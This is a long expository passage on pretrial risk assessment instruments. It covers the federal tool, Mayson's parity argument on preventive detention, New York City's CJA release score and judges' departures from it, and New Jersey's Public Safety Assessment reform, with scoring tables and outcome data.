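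For most of those years, federal judges forecast danger without a statistical instrument. The federal Pretrial Risk Assessment, developed around 2009, uses more than a dozen facts, including felony convictions, missed court dates, pending cases, the current charge, age, education, employment, housing, drug and alcohol problems, and citizenship. The students in the Manhattan detention pens had asked about some of these. The instrument combines the risks of failure to appear and rearrest in one score and does not separately estimate the risk of violent crime.

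In its validation data, 10% of people in the highest-risk group had a new arrest of any kind before their cases ended, a lower rate than the label "high risk" might suggest. Selective labels may make this figure too low. Even an accurate figure would not give a judge the chance that this defendant will seriously hurt someone, which is what matters most under the Act.

The same problem affects other instruments. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) notes that many of them do not distinguish a felony rearrest from a misdemeanor one. It also cites research in which mock jurors who saw labels such as "high risk" greatly overestimated the probability those labels represented.

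### Detaining people who face no charge

Mayson asks readers to imagine a state that runs a risk assessment at its motor vehicle offices. A computer checks each visitor's criminal record and flags anyone with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months, roughly the figure for the high-risk group on a Florida pretrial instrument. The state then jails those people briefly. Most people would object, and Mayson asks why the same risk should be enough to jail a defendant.

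Under what she calls the parity principle, the state has no more authority to restrain a defendant for general dangerousness than to restrain an equally risky person who faces no charge. The principle does not cover detention to prevent flight or protect witnesses, because those risks arise from the prosecution itself. A judge may still treat the charge as evidence of risk. If a recent robbery charge raises someone's forecast risk from 5% to 15%, the proper comparison is with an uncharged person whose risk is 15%.

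One reply is that a defendant has probably done something wrong and has therefore lost some protection, which would explain why the state may hold the defendant and not the driver. Albert Alschuler argues a version of this in *Preventative Pretrial Detention and the Failure of Interest-Balancing Approaches to Due Process*, where he says preventive detention requires significant proof of past wrongdoing or of an inability to control one's behaviour. Mayson objects that this view treats guilt as a reason for jail before anyone has proved it, when fewer than 70% of felony arrests end in conviction. Her objection is strong against the 1984 Act, under which probable cause is enough, but weaker against a law that required convincing proof of a serious crime at the detention hearing. The District of Columbia's 1970 law came closer to that standard.

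Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen argue that the state is responsible for what a dangerous person does after it releases him. Mayson answers with the example of a juror whom a court sequesters during a trial and who commits an assault a week after going home. Nobody would blame the court for releasing the juror, because it had no authority to keep him. The state's responsibility for a release therefore depends on whether it had authority to detain the person, which is the point in dispute.

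The argument for detention can also rest on costs and benefits alone, since a defendant is already in custody and the state does not have to find and arrest him. Mayson tests this with ten people who each have a 10% chance of committing an aggravated assault. Using published estimates, she puts the cost of detention at $40,300 each, or $403,000 in total. Detaining all ten would prevent one assault, with an estimated cost to the victim and society of $119,812. Detention would break even only if each defendant's risk were about 33.6%. For people not already in custody, arrests would add about $9,000 in total and raise the threshold to 34.4%. That difference is far too small to justify a separate rule for defendants.

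Existing instruments do not find groups with anything like that risk of violence. These are the rates that Mayson collected for people in the highest-risk categories:

| Instrument | Outcome | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment | Any new arrest | Until the case ended | 10% |
| Public Safety Assessment | Any new arrest | Up to six months | 23% |
| COMPAS | Any new arrest | Six months | 42% |
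| Public Safety Assessment | Arrest for violent crime | Up to six months | 8.6% |
| COMPAS | Arrest for violent crime | Six months | 8% |

An 8.6% risk is more than four times the rate in two studies of released defendants generally, which found that 1.8% to 1.9% were rearrested for a violent crime. But a court that detained 100 people with an 8.6% risk would prevent about nine such arrests and jail about 91 people who would not have been rearrested for a violent crime. By Mayson's cost figures, detaining ten people at that risk would cost $403,000 and prevent about $103,000 in harm, if the average violent crime were as costly as an aggravated assault.

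These sums are rough, and the errors run in both directions. Some violent crimes never lead to an arrest, and a murder costs far more than an assault. But the estimate of detention's cost relies on a study that inferred the value of freedom from what defendants would pay for bail. Its figure of $1,050 for 90 days partly reflects how little money they had. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson later asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention does grave harm, and that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it.

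Detention may also cause some of the crime it is supposed to prevent. Baughman (2023) argues in *Taming Dangerousness* that pretrial liberty and public safety do not really conflict, because neglecting liberty has made crime more likely. In earlier research that gives this some support, Mayson, Paul Heaton and Megan Stevenson found that detaining people charged with misdemeanors in Houston increased their chance of a new charge within 18 months. That finding may not hold for people facing the serious felony charges that the 1984 Act covers.

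Supporters of preventive detention reply that if judges cannot openly detain dangerous people, they may go back to detaining them through high bail. The National Center for State Courts' *Preventive Detention* includes the argument that a fair and transparent process for detaining high-risk defendants could almost eliminate money from the system. This is a good reason to prefer an open hearing to a hidden forecast, but it does not settle how high the risk must be to justify detention.

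Mayson would still allow preventive detention for a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months, if no lesser restriction would reduce that risk enough. She would have legislatures or judges state the probability they consider substantial. She expects that the few people who meet this test will mostly be defendants facing credible charges of recent, serious violence. She also concedes that her principle carries a danger, since a state could achieve parity by lowering the protection that everyone else now has.

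## New York City's release assessment and the judges who depart from it

New York judges, unlike federal judges, may not detain a defendant because they expect the defendant to commit a new crime. Under state law, they must decide what it will take to bring the person back to court, which is the question Vera's students tried to answer in the 1960s. The city created the Pretrial Services Agency in 1973 to continue Vera's work, and in 1977 it became a separate nonprofit, the New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA). CJA staff still interview nearly everyone the police hold for arraignment. They turn the answers and the criminal record into a score, and give a release recommendation to the judge, the prosecutor and the defence. From 2021 to 2023, CJA recommended release on recognizance (ROR) for 88% of these people, and judges granted it to 63%.

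### What the law asks of the judge

Before its recent reforms, New York already required judges to consider how much control over a defendant was "necessary to secure his court attendance when required" (Justia, *2018 New York Laws*, 2018). The bail law that the legislature passed in 2019, effective in January 2020, kept that purpose but eliminated money bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies.

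Under the current statute, published by the New York State Senate as *Securing order; when required; alternatives available; standard to be applied*, a judge must decide whether the defendant "poses a risk of flight to avoid prosecution" and then choose the degree of control needed to reasonably assure the defendant's return to court. For most charges, the judge must release the defendant on recognizance unless that would not be enough, in which case the judge can add only non-monetary conditions such as supervised release. For a list of "qualifying" offences, which includes nearly all violent felonies, the judge may also set bail or, if the charge is a felony, order detention. Judges in the city could set bail in 34% of cases in 2024, according to *Bail Reform at Five Years* (Rempel, Lu and Monaghan, 2026).

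The legislature has amended the law three times. In 2020 it made more charges eligible for bail. In 2022 it told judges to consider violations of protection orders, any history of using or possessing a firearm, and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. In 2023 it removed a requirement to choose the "least restrictive" condition, hoping that judges would set bail more often. Rempel and colleagues found that orders for bail or detention instead fell slightly after the change.

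Judges responded much more to changes in their options. Between 2019 and 2024, the statewide share of nonviolent felony cases ending in bail or detention at arraignment fell from 50% to 26%. For violent felonies, where bail remained available, the share fell from 69% to 50% as the law made supervised release an option in every case. But in New York City, ROR for violent felonies also fell by 11 percentage points, to 25%, while non-monetary conditions rose from 2% to 34%. Supervised release therefore seems to have replaced some ROR as well as some bail. ideas42 had warned of this "net-widening," in which a milder alternative to jail extends control to people who did not need it.

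### From community ties to eight factors

CJA's previous instrument, in use from 2003 to 2019, already used statistically derived weights, but four of its six questions resembled those Vera's students had asked. Staff asked whether the person had a phone, an address in the New York area, full-time work or study, and someone expected at arraignment. The other two questions concerned past warrants and open cases. Scores ran from −13 to +12.

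The city hired two research groups, Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, to develop the replacement. *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020) describes their method. They began with about a million arrests from 2009 to 2015 in which the case continued past arraignment. They wanted to predict whether a person would miss a hearing and have the court issue a bench warrant, an order to arrest the person and bring them in. They counted one such hearing as a failure, even if the person came back the next day, because they could not separate quick returns from real flight in the data. The score therefore predicts something broader than the "flight to avoid prosecution" in the statute.

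Working separately, the two groups tested about 2,000 ways of measuring convictions, warrants, pending cases and community ties. How recently a person had a warrant mattered a great deal. Among people released in 2014, 30.5% of those with a bench warrant in the past year missed court, compared with 18.3% of those whose last warrant was two to five years old and 9.9% of those with none in five years. The 2003 instrument had recorded only whether a warrant existed, not its date.

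The groups then combined their results in a logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each fact a weight. They rejected more opaque machine-learning methods because they wanted defence lawyers to be able to find errors and correct the score during the hearing. They then converted the weights to points by rounding. A bench warrant in the past year, with a weight of 0.738, lowers the score by six points, and a felony conviction in the past ten years, with a weight of 0.128, lowers it by one.

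The final list of scored factors does not include jobs or family, though both earned Walter Layne points in the 1960s. People with full-time work or study had missed court less often than those without (9.9% against 15.7%), but other factors improved the forecast more. CJA still prints the person's job and household on the form, where the judge can see them.

### Scoring one person

The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's current guide lists eight factors in its release assessment. Everyone starts with 25 points, and staff subtract from there. A hypothetical man missed a hearing 18 months ago, was convicted of a misdemeanor two years ago, and has another case open. He has lived at his last two addresses for a total of four years and has a mobile phone.

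| Factor | Possible deduction | His circumstances | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since last bench warrant | 6 within a year, 4 for one to two years, 3 for two to five years | 18 months | 4 |
| Two or more bench warrants in five years | 2 | One | 0 |
| Any conviction in the past year | 2 | None | 0 |
| Misdemeanor convictions in three years | 1 for one, 2 for two, 3 for three or more | One | 1 |
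| Felony conviction in ten years | 1 | None | 0 |
| Pending case | 3 | One | 3 |
| Time at last two addresses | 5 for no address, 2 for under three years | Four years | 0 |
| No phone number | 3 | Has a phone | 0 |
| Total | 25 | | 8 |

His score is 17, and 72% of people released with scores of 16 to 18 return for every required court date. CJA's recommendation for him depends on the charge.

| Score | Misdemeanor | Nonviolent felony | Violent felony |
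|---|---|---|---|
| 19–25 | ROR | ROR | ROR |
| 16–18 | ROR | ROR | Consider all options |
| 12–15 | ROR | Consider all options | Consider all options |
| 0–11 | ROR not recommended | ROR not recommended | ROR not recommended |

CJA recommends ROR for this defendant if the charge is petty theft or a nonviolent felony. If it is a violent felony, the recommendation is "consider all options," which covers ROR, supervised release and bail. Without a phone number, the defendant would have 14 points, and the recommendation for a nonviolent felony would also change. The number and addresses count even if staff have not verified them, whereas Vera's students had to verify such information.

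Convictions and warrants from other states do not affect the score. CJA makes no recommendation for people charged with murder, attempted murder, escape or bail jumping.

### The stricter cut-off for violent felonies

CJA holds people charged with violent felonies to a stricter standard, although they are more likely to return to court. Among people released in 2014, 9.7% of those charged with a violent felony missed court, compared with 12.0% for other felonies and 13.7% for misdemeanors. Judges had released a smaller share of the violent felony group, so part of the difference may come from judges choosing more carefully whom to release. But *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) reports that later studies found the same pattern after controlling for other facts about the defendants.

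The researchers set the cut-offs so that CJA would recommend ROR for as many people as possible without increasing the number who missed court. In half of the 2014 cases, 7,510 people had missed court, so the researchers looked for the lowest cut-off that would produce about the same number. They projected that a single cut-off for everyone would keep the total steady, but that 41% more people charged with violent felonies would miss court and 6% fewer people charged with misdemeanors would. They therefore matched the numbers separately for each type of charge, which produced minimum scores of 12, 16 and 19.

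With this method, the new recommendations reflect the caution of earlier judges. In 2014, judges released 72% of people charged with violent felonies and 89% of those charged with misdemeanors at some point before their cases ended. The new cut-offs would have recommended ROR for 76% and 94%, respectively. Goh and colleagues write that the system "bakes in" an assumption that judges will want greater certainty before releasing someone accused of violence. The statute sets the same standard of reasonable assurance for all these charges, though one can defend the difference on the ground that a missed court date does more damage in a robbery case than in a shoplifting case.

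The choice of cut-offs also explains most of the difference between the old instrument and the new one. On the 2014 cases, the new score ranked people hardly better than the old, with the AUC rising only from 0.670 to 0.677, but the share whom CJA would recommend for ROR rose from 34.8% to 88.4%. The researchers projected that this would not increase missed court dates. For people who had been out on bail, they used actual attendance records, which assumes that these people would have attended just as reliably with no money at stake.

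### How well the score predicts return

The researchers also had to deal with selective labels, since 16% of people in the 2014 cases stayed in jail until their cases ended, so the data couldn't show whether they would have returned to court. The researchers estimated this with a statistical model and included the estimates in the return rates printed on the form. At a score of 9, for example, about 64% of released people made every court date, but the estimate for everyone with that score, released or not, was 59%. The correction can use only facts in the data, so it misses any other reasons judges had for jailing people.

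CJA researchers have since tested the instrument on people arraigned in 2022 and 2023. In *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment*, Kitzmiller and Gewirtz (2025) found an AUC of 0.796, according to Goh and colleagues, a large improvement on 0.677 for an instrument whose factors had not changed. The gap in appearance rates between high and low scorers has also widened. In the 2014 data, 93% of people with a perfect 25 made every court date, compared with 42% of those with 0 to 3 points. The rates that CJA adopted in March 2026 are 96% and 30%.

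Among people whom CJA recommended for ROR and who were released before trial, 90% made every court date. The rate was 92% for violent felonies, 86% for nonviolent felonies and 90% for misdemeanors. These rates cover everyone released, including people under supervision or on bail. This matters little for misdemeanors, because judges usually granted ROR in those cases. They usually did not grant it in violent felony cases, so the 92% rate partly reflects appearances by people who had a case manager calling them or a relative's money at stake.

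### What judges did in 251,917 cases

Goh and colleagues compared CJA's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 New York City arraignments from 2021 to 2023. They left out cases that ended at arraignment and people whom the police had released with a ticket to appear in court, because CJA does not interview them.

| Charge | CJA recommended ROR | Judges granted ROR when CJA recommended it | Judges withheld ROR when CJA advised against it |
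|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |

Judges withheld ROR in 75% of all violent felony cases, so they would often have agreed with a warning by chance, and the high agreement in the last column is weak evidence that they heed warnings. When CJA recommended ROR for someone charged with a violent felony, judges set bail or ordered detention in 41% of cases and chose supervised release in another 29%. A bail order is also more likely to lead to jail than it used to be. Rempel and colleagues found that the share of people with bail set statewide who paid it within five days of arraignment fell from 36% in 2019 to 19% in 2024.

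Judges granted ROR to only 39% of people charged with a violent felony who had the maximum 25 points, and to 17% of those with 19 to 22. For nonviolent felonies, judges followed 72% of ROR recommendations in the Bronx, but between 39% and 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Each borough has its own district attorney, and older research suggests that prosecutors' requests strongly influence judges, but the study had no data on those requests.

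Goh and colleagues say they cannot tell whether judges looked at the score. A judge who ignores the form will still agree with it much of the time, especially in misdemeanor cases, where the form usually recommends release and judges usually grant it. A low rate of agreement also need not mean that judges read the recommendation and rejected it. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency planned to send trained observers to arraignments to record whether anyone mentioned the assessment, which would be a more direct test of whether judges use it.

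A comparison with the older instrument gives some indirect evidence of whether judges rely on the recommendation. In 2019, new cut-offs more than doubled the share of people whom CJA recommended for ROR. If judges relied on the recommendation, they should have granted ROR much more often afterwards.

| Charge | 2014: CJA recommended ROR | 2014: judges granted ROR | 2021–2023: CJA recommended ROR | 2021–2023: judges granted ROR |
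|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 36.3% | 77.3% | 92% | 78% |
| Nonviolent felony | 28.1% | 45.7% | 77% | 42% |
| Violent felony | 38.5% | 33.9% | 79% | 25% |

In 2014, judges granted ROR in misdemeanor cases far more often than CJA recommended it. By 2021 they granted it less often than CJA recommended, though their own practice had changed little. Other things also differed between the two years, including the bail law, the pandemic, and the number of people who got a ticket and never met a CJA interviewer. Violent felony cases allow a closer comparison because few of those defendants can get a ticket. The figures from Rempel and colleagues imply that judges granted ROR in about 36% of the city's violent felony cases in 2019. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) reports 35.5% for the new form's first four months, which ended when the pandemic closed the courts.

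In Vera's first-year experiment, by contrast, a recommendation made release far more likely, probably because it gave judges facts they had lacked. Today judges get the criminal record anyway, and CJA's form mostly adds a calculation. The recent figures make it unlikely that the recommendation has a large effect, but they cannot show that it has none, because there was no control group like Vera's.

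### Racial gaps

CJA recommended ROR at nearly the same rate for the three largest groups, 87% for Black people, 88% for Hispanic people and 85% for white people. The gap was wider under the 2003 instrument, when CJA recommended ROR for 31.7% of Black people and 41.1% of white people in 2014. The new score was also well calibrated by race in the 2014 data. Among people with all 25 points, an estimated 92% of Black people and 95% of white people would make every court date.

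Judges' decisions differed much more. These are the results for people charged with violent felonies whom CJA recommended for ROR:

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge granted ROR | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail | 44% | 39% | 29% |

The gap between Black and white people was 17 percentage points for release on recognizance (ROR) and 15 for bail. When Goh and colleagues compared people who were alike in borough, year, age, sex, type of charge, criminal history and housing, the gaps shrank to 9 points for ROR and 6 for bail.

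The part that disappeared may not be justified. Criminal history and housing already lower a person's score, so Goh and colleagues argue that judges "overrated" these factors by holding them against people whom CJA still considered likely to return. That is a reasonable reading, but judges could also have wanted more certainty than CJA does. Someone with 19 points is less likely to return than someone with 25, so a stricter judge would release fewer people with old warrants without counting anything twice. But such a judge would still release nearly everyone with a perfect score, and in violent felony cases most people with a perfect score did not get ROR.

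The remaining 9 points could reflect racial bias, or differences between cases that are not in the data. The study had data only on broad types of charge, one of which combined robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping, and none on the strength of the evidence. Goh and colleagues do not claim to have shown overt bias.

### The judges' possible reply

A judge could answer these findings by pointing to the statute, under which simply adopting CJA's recommendation would arguably be illegal. The court "must consider and take into account" a list of facts, and CJA's score leaves out several of them, including juvenile record, violations of protection orders, firearm history and serious harm. The charge affects the recommendation but not the score. CJA's older form carried a printed notice that it did not consider the defendant's mental condition, the weight of the evidence or the possible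 sentence, which were then among the statutory criteria.

Goh and colleagues concede this tension in the statute. They answer that the judge considers the listed facts in order to decide how much control will bring the person back to court, so a fact unrelated to returning should not change the decision. A judge might respond that averages are a poor guide to someone who faces 20 years in prison and has every reason to run. The return rates cannot rule this out, because the people who seemed most likely to run may have stayed in jail. It is harder to believe that most of the people charged with violent felonies whom CJA recommended for ROR fit that description.

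The departures look more like concern about danger. Judges followed ROR recommendations in 48% of violent felony cases involving assault, but in only 11% of those involving guns or other weapons. Yet Goh's colleagues at the Data Collaborative for Justice, a research centre, studied 2022 arraignments and found that people charged with weapons felonies were more likely than others to attend court, after controlling for other factors. The 2022 amendment on firearm history cannot be the main reason for the low rate in weapons cases, because judges followed only 14% of ROR recommendations in those cases in 2021. In violent felony cases where CJA recommended ROR, judges were also 17 percentage points more likely to grant it to women than to comparable men, although in the 2014 data men and women with scores that high returned to court at almost the same rate.

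None of this proves what any particular judge was thinking, but judges must explain their choice of release terms on the record or in writing, and those explanations could show how often the stated reason concerns flight. The Data Collaborative's study suggested that CJA could make the score somewhat more accurate by including the type of charge. That would raise the scores of people charged with weapons felonies, which might widen the disagreement between judges and the assessment, because judges are now least willing to grant ROR to this group.

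## The Public Safety Assessment and New Jersey's reform

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age, current charge and court records to forecast missed court dates, new arrests and violence. It needs no interview, unlike New York's release assessment, which still depends on a few interview answers, such as where the defendant has lived and whether they have a phone number. New Jersey adopted the PSA statewide in 2017, in a reform that also almost ended money bail.

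### A score without an interview

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, paid for the research behind the PSA. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, say the work began in 2013 and courts first used the tool in 2014. They report a dataset of 1.5 million cases, while *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* gives about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. The larger number may include cases that the researchers collected but could not use.

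The foundation wanted an instrument that any county could afford to run on everyone it arrested. Interviews take staff time, and someone has to check the answers, as Vera's students did by telephone. The foundation's researchers also concluded that answers about jobs, housing and drug use did not improve the forecast once they had the right facts from court records. As in New York, having a job can be associated with better court attendance and still add little to what the record already shows.

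Dropping the interview makes the score quick enough to calculate at a police station, where New Jersey officers now use it. It also means that community ties cannot improve a defendant's score. Two people of the same age with no record get identical scores on the same charge, even if one has a family and a job in the city and the other arrived last week.

### The nine factors and their points

In *How the PSA Works*, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which now publishes the PSA's rules, defines the three outcomes. A failure to appear is a missed hearing that leads the court to issue a warrant or take a similar step. New criminal activity, which APPR now calls "new criminal arrest," is any arrest during release, including by citation or summons. The third outcome is an arrest for a violent offence.

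Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, print the full set of points:

| Factor | Failure to appear | New criminal activity | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
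| Past felony conviction | 1, unless a misdemeanor already counts | 1 | 1, unless a misdemeanor already counts |
| Past violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence of incarceration | – | 2 | – |
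| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A past sentence counts only if it was for 14 days or more, according to NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, a worksheet from the national association of criminal defence lawyers. Four or more points in the last column raise the violence flag. The other two totals convert to scores from 1 to 6:

| Score | Failure-to-appear points | New-criminal-activity points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
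| 2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 |

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for burglary, treated here as a nonviolent charge. He has a pending drug case, one misdemeanor conviction for theft and one missed hearing eight months ago, and he has never served a sentence. For failure to appear, he gets one point for the pending case, one for the conviction and two for the missed hearing, a total of four, which converts to a score of 4. For new criminal activity, he gets two points for his age, three for the pending case, one for the conviction and one for the missed hearing, a total of seven, which converts to a score of 5. He has two points toward the violence flag, too few to trigger it.

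If he were 23, he would lose the two points for age and his score for new criminal activity would fall to 4. If the charge were a violent assault, he would have four points toward the flag, enough for the PSA to raise it even though he has no violent convictions.

APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits courts from scoring by hand, to avoid mistakes, and requires staff to report the three results separately. Automated scoring can still mislead if the data entered are wrong. Faddoul and colleagues cite a San Francisco case in which a data-entry error made a defendant look low-risk, and the defendant committed a murder after release.

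### From scores to advice

The PSA gives the same scores for the same facts everywhere. Each jurisdiction writes its own decision framework, a policy rule that turns the scores and the charge into a release recommendation. APPR now calls this a release conditions matrix.

The framework that Dane County, Wisconsin, used when researchers began studying it would have recommended cash bail for the man accused of burglary because one of his scores was 5. If he had been 23, with both scores at 4, it would have recommended a signature bond, which requires a promise but no money up front. New Jersey's framework never recommends cash bail. It recommends release on recognizance, release with one of four levels of monitoring, or no release.

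Identical PSA scores can also lead to opposite recommendations in different places. Suppose police arrest a 28-year-old with no record for possessing a sawed-off shotgun. The PSA gives the lowest score on both scales and no flag. Dane County's framework would have recommended a signature bond, assuming the county did not count possession as a serious violent offence. In New Jersey, a 2022 law requires the state's pretrial staff to recommend against release for certain gun charges. The recommendations differ because lawmakers and officials in each place made different decisions about guns.

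New Jersey also changed its advice on the same score within a few months. At the start of 2017, police could seek to jail someone who scored 4 or higher on either scale under the attorney general's guidelines. In May the threshold dropped to 3. The change gave officers official support for jailing a person with a 3 for a night or two, although that person was no more likely to miss court than before.

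A county could not determine where to set these thresholds from better data alone. As Imai, Shin and colleagues argue in *Triage Score* (2026), a risk score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene, not how much bail or detention would change that outcome. Among people with the same high score, some might return to court because they had money at stake, some would return anyway, and some would do worse after losing a job in jail.

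### What New Jersey changed in 2017

Before the reform, New Jersey courts could openly refuse release only to people charged with certain very serious offences. To hold anyone else, they set high bail, a practice Freed and Wald had found in other states in 1964. A jail study also found that on one day in October 2012, 1,547 people, or 12% of the jail population, were held on bail of $2,500 or less. Rabner (2020), the state's chief justice, credits this study with starting the reform.

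Ending money bail without a new power to detain would have forced judges to release some people they considered dangerous. New Jersey therefore needed a constitutional amendment allowing courts to deny release. In 2014, 62% of voters approved it, according to Arnold Ventures' *The Facts on New Jersey Bail Reform*. The amendment and the accompanying law took effect on January 1, 2017. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019) describes the new process.

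A police officer first chooses between a summons, which sends the person home with a court date, and a warrant, which means jail. An officer who is considering a warrant takes fingerprints and gets a preliminary PSA based on the person's record in New Jersey. A judicial officer must approve the warrant. Before 2017, the judicial officer usually set bail at once, and anyone who could pay right away went home from the police station. Now everyone charged on a warrant goes to jail until a first hearing, which must take place within 48 hours.

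Pretrial staff then add any convictions from other states, which can change the score, and apply the framework. The judge reads the scores and the recommendation into the record. Public defenders agreed to represent everyone at this hearing without first checking who could afford a lawyer, which helped the courts hold it sooner. The average wait fell from 5.7 days to 1.2.

The judge cannot detain anyone unless the prosecutor asks. If the prosecutor does, the defendant usually waits in jail for about a week, including adjournments, until the detention hearing. The law also set time limits for indictment and trial, with an overall limit of two years. If the prosecution misses a deadline, the court must release the defendant.

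Judges can still set money bail but rarely do. Anderson and colleagues found three cases in 2017 in which money bail was the initial condition of release. Law360's *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working In NJ?* reports that courts set bail for 102 of 44,383 eligible defendants in 2018, including 90 who had broken a release condition.

### The independent evaluation

Anderson and colleagues work for MDRC, a research organisation that evaluates social programmes. Arnold Ventures paid for both their study and the PSA. They had records of about 1.78 million arrests from 2009 to 2017, and used the trend up to June 2016 to predict what 2017 would have looked like without the reform. They left out the second half of 2016 because courts were already training staff and trying out parts of the new system. They estimated the reform's effect as the difference between the prediction and what happened in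 2017.

Police made fewer arrests than predicted. In July 2017 there were 15,264, or 12.5% below the prediction, and the whole drop was in minor charges. The change surprised the researchers, who suggest that extra paperwork and supervision discouraged officers from making trivial arrests. To keep it from distorting the other results, they looked separately at indictable charges, New Jersey's equivalent of felonies, where the number of arrests had not changed. These are the results for July 2017:

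| People arrested on indictable charges | Predicted without the reform | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Charged by warrant | 51.3% | 43.3% |
| Booked into jail | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| In jail at least 3 days | 29.9% | 25.7% |
| In jail at least 10 days | 20.6% | 13.0% |
| In jail at least 30 days | 13.1% | 8.5% |

More people went to jail, because nobody could pay bail at the police station any longer, but they got out much sooner. Over the year, 62.7% of people with indictable charges were released without conditions, compared with a predicted 53.5%. Most of those released without conditions had a summons.

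The evaluation also found that 7.3% of people with indictable charges remained in jail after detention hearings, compared with a predicted 21.9%, a fall of two-thirds. But the old system had no detention hearings, so the prediction counts everyone who had not paid bail by the first appearance. Some of them would have paid later, so the drop of about a third in long jail stays is a better guide to how much detention the reform prevented.

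### Jail population, appearance and rearrest

The study followed people for only 30 days and did not measure missed court dates or new arrests. The state courts compared those outcomes for 2014 and 2017 and found that the appearance rate fell from 92.7% to 89.4%, while the share of released people charged with a new indictable offence rose from 12.7% to 13.7%, according to Law360.

These changes are small for a system that released more people and required almost none of them to pay money, but the results did get worse. The share of people who missed court rose from 7.3% to 10.6%, an increase of nearly half. A simple comparison of two years can't show whether people behaved differently without bail, because the courts may have released riskier people whom they would previously have kept in jail.

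New Jersey's jail population fell by 40%, or about 6,000 people, between October 2012 and October 2018, according to Associated Press' *New study of NJ bail overhaul shows fewer people in jail*. That period starts more than four years before the law took effect in 2017, and some of the decline came before then, although advocates often credit the reform with all of it. R Street Institute's *New Jersey sets an example in data-driven justice* puts the fall in the first months of the new system at 15.8%. A total drop of 40% would require a further 29% drop at other times in the period.

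The New Jersey Judiciary's report on 2022 to 2024 shows how the pandemic disrupted the results. Courts suspended jury trials, and cases took much longer.

| Year of arrest | Case finished by October of the next year | Charged with a new indictable offence while released |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 78.2% | 13.7–13.8% |
| 2020 | 47.7% | 20.3% |
| 2021 | 49.5% | 20.7% |
| 2022 | 53.6% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | 46.9% | 17.6% |

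Someone who waits a year for trial has more time to be arrested than someone who waits three months, so part of the rise was inevitable. New laws also led the courts to erase many minor cases from their records, which removed low-risk people from the later figures. Police charged a larger share of people by warrant after 2019, which suggests that the later defendants were riskier. The rate for the most serious violent and gun offences stayed between 1% and 1.5% from 2021 to 2023.

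The jail population rose again to a peak of 9,340 in 2022, roughly its 2018 level. But the number of people held on bail of $2,500 or less has stayed low, at fewer than 100 in each October count since 2020. The racial imbalance has persisted. Black people, who are about 15% of the state's residents, made up about 54% of the jail population in 2012 and 2018, 60% in 2021 and 55.9% in 2024.

### How much of this was the score

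New Jersey introduced the PSA together with detention hearings, monitoring, faster first appearances and trial deadlines, while nearly eliminating bail. Anderson and colleagues estimate the effect of the whole package and do not try to separate the effects of its parts. Separating them is difficult even in smaller reforms. For example, McLean County, Illinois, began using the PSA and its decision framework on the same day in January 2016, according to *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025).

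Several of the New Jersey results suggest that factors other than the PSA score reduced jailing. Officers can issue a summons without requesting a PSA, so no one looked at a score for many of the people who went straight home. One would expect ending bail and holding hearings four days earlier to shorten jail stays, whatever forecast the judge had. The counties that had jailed the most people tended to show the largest drops. In Hudson County, the share in jail after the detention hearing was 6.5%, compared with a predicted 31.9%, while in Morris County it was 9.1%, compared with a predicted 10.6%.

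Counties used the same PSA and framework, but the share of people still in jail after a detention hearing ranged from 1.3% in Bergen County to 15.7% in Somerset County. Differences in the cases could explain some of this gap, but local prosecutors probably explain some of it too. Among people with indictable charges whom police brought in on a warrant, 63% got the result the framework recommended at the first appearance, 24% got something stricter, and 13% got something more lenient. More than a third of the mismatches arose because the prosecutor sought detention against the framework's recommendation, and about a third because the prosecutor did not seek it when the framework recommended against release.

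In gun cases, too, the outcome can differ from what pretrial staff recommend. The New Jersey Judiciary told legislators in 2026 that the 2022 gun law changed only the staff's recommendations, and that a judge still needs a motion from the prosecutor to detain anyone. In the year to June 2025, police brought 146 charges by warrant under a list of gun laws, and 74 of those charges were against defendants who were detained. Detention was clearly not automatic, although these figures count charges rather than defendants, and one defendant can face several charges.

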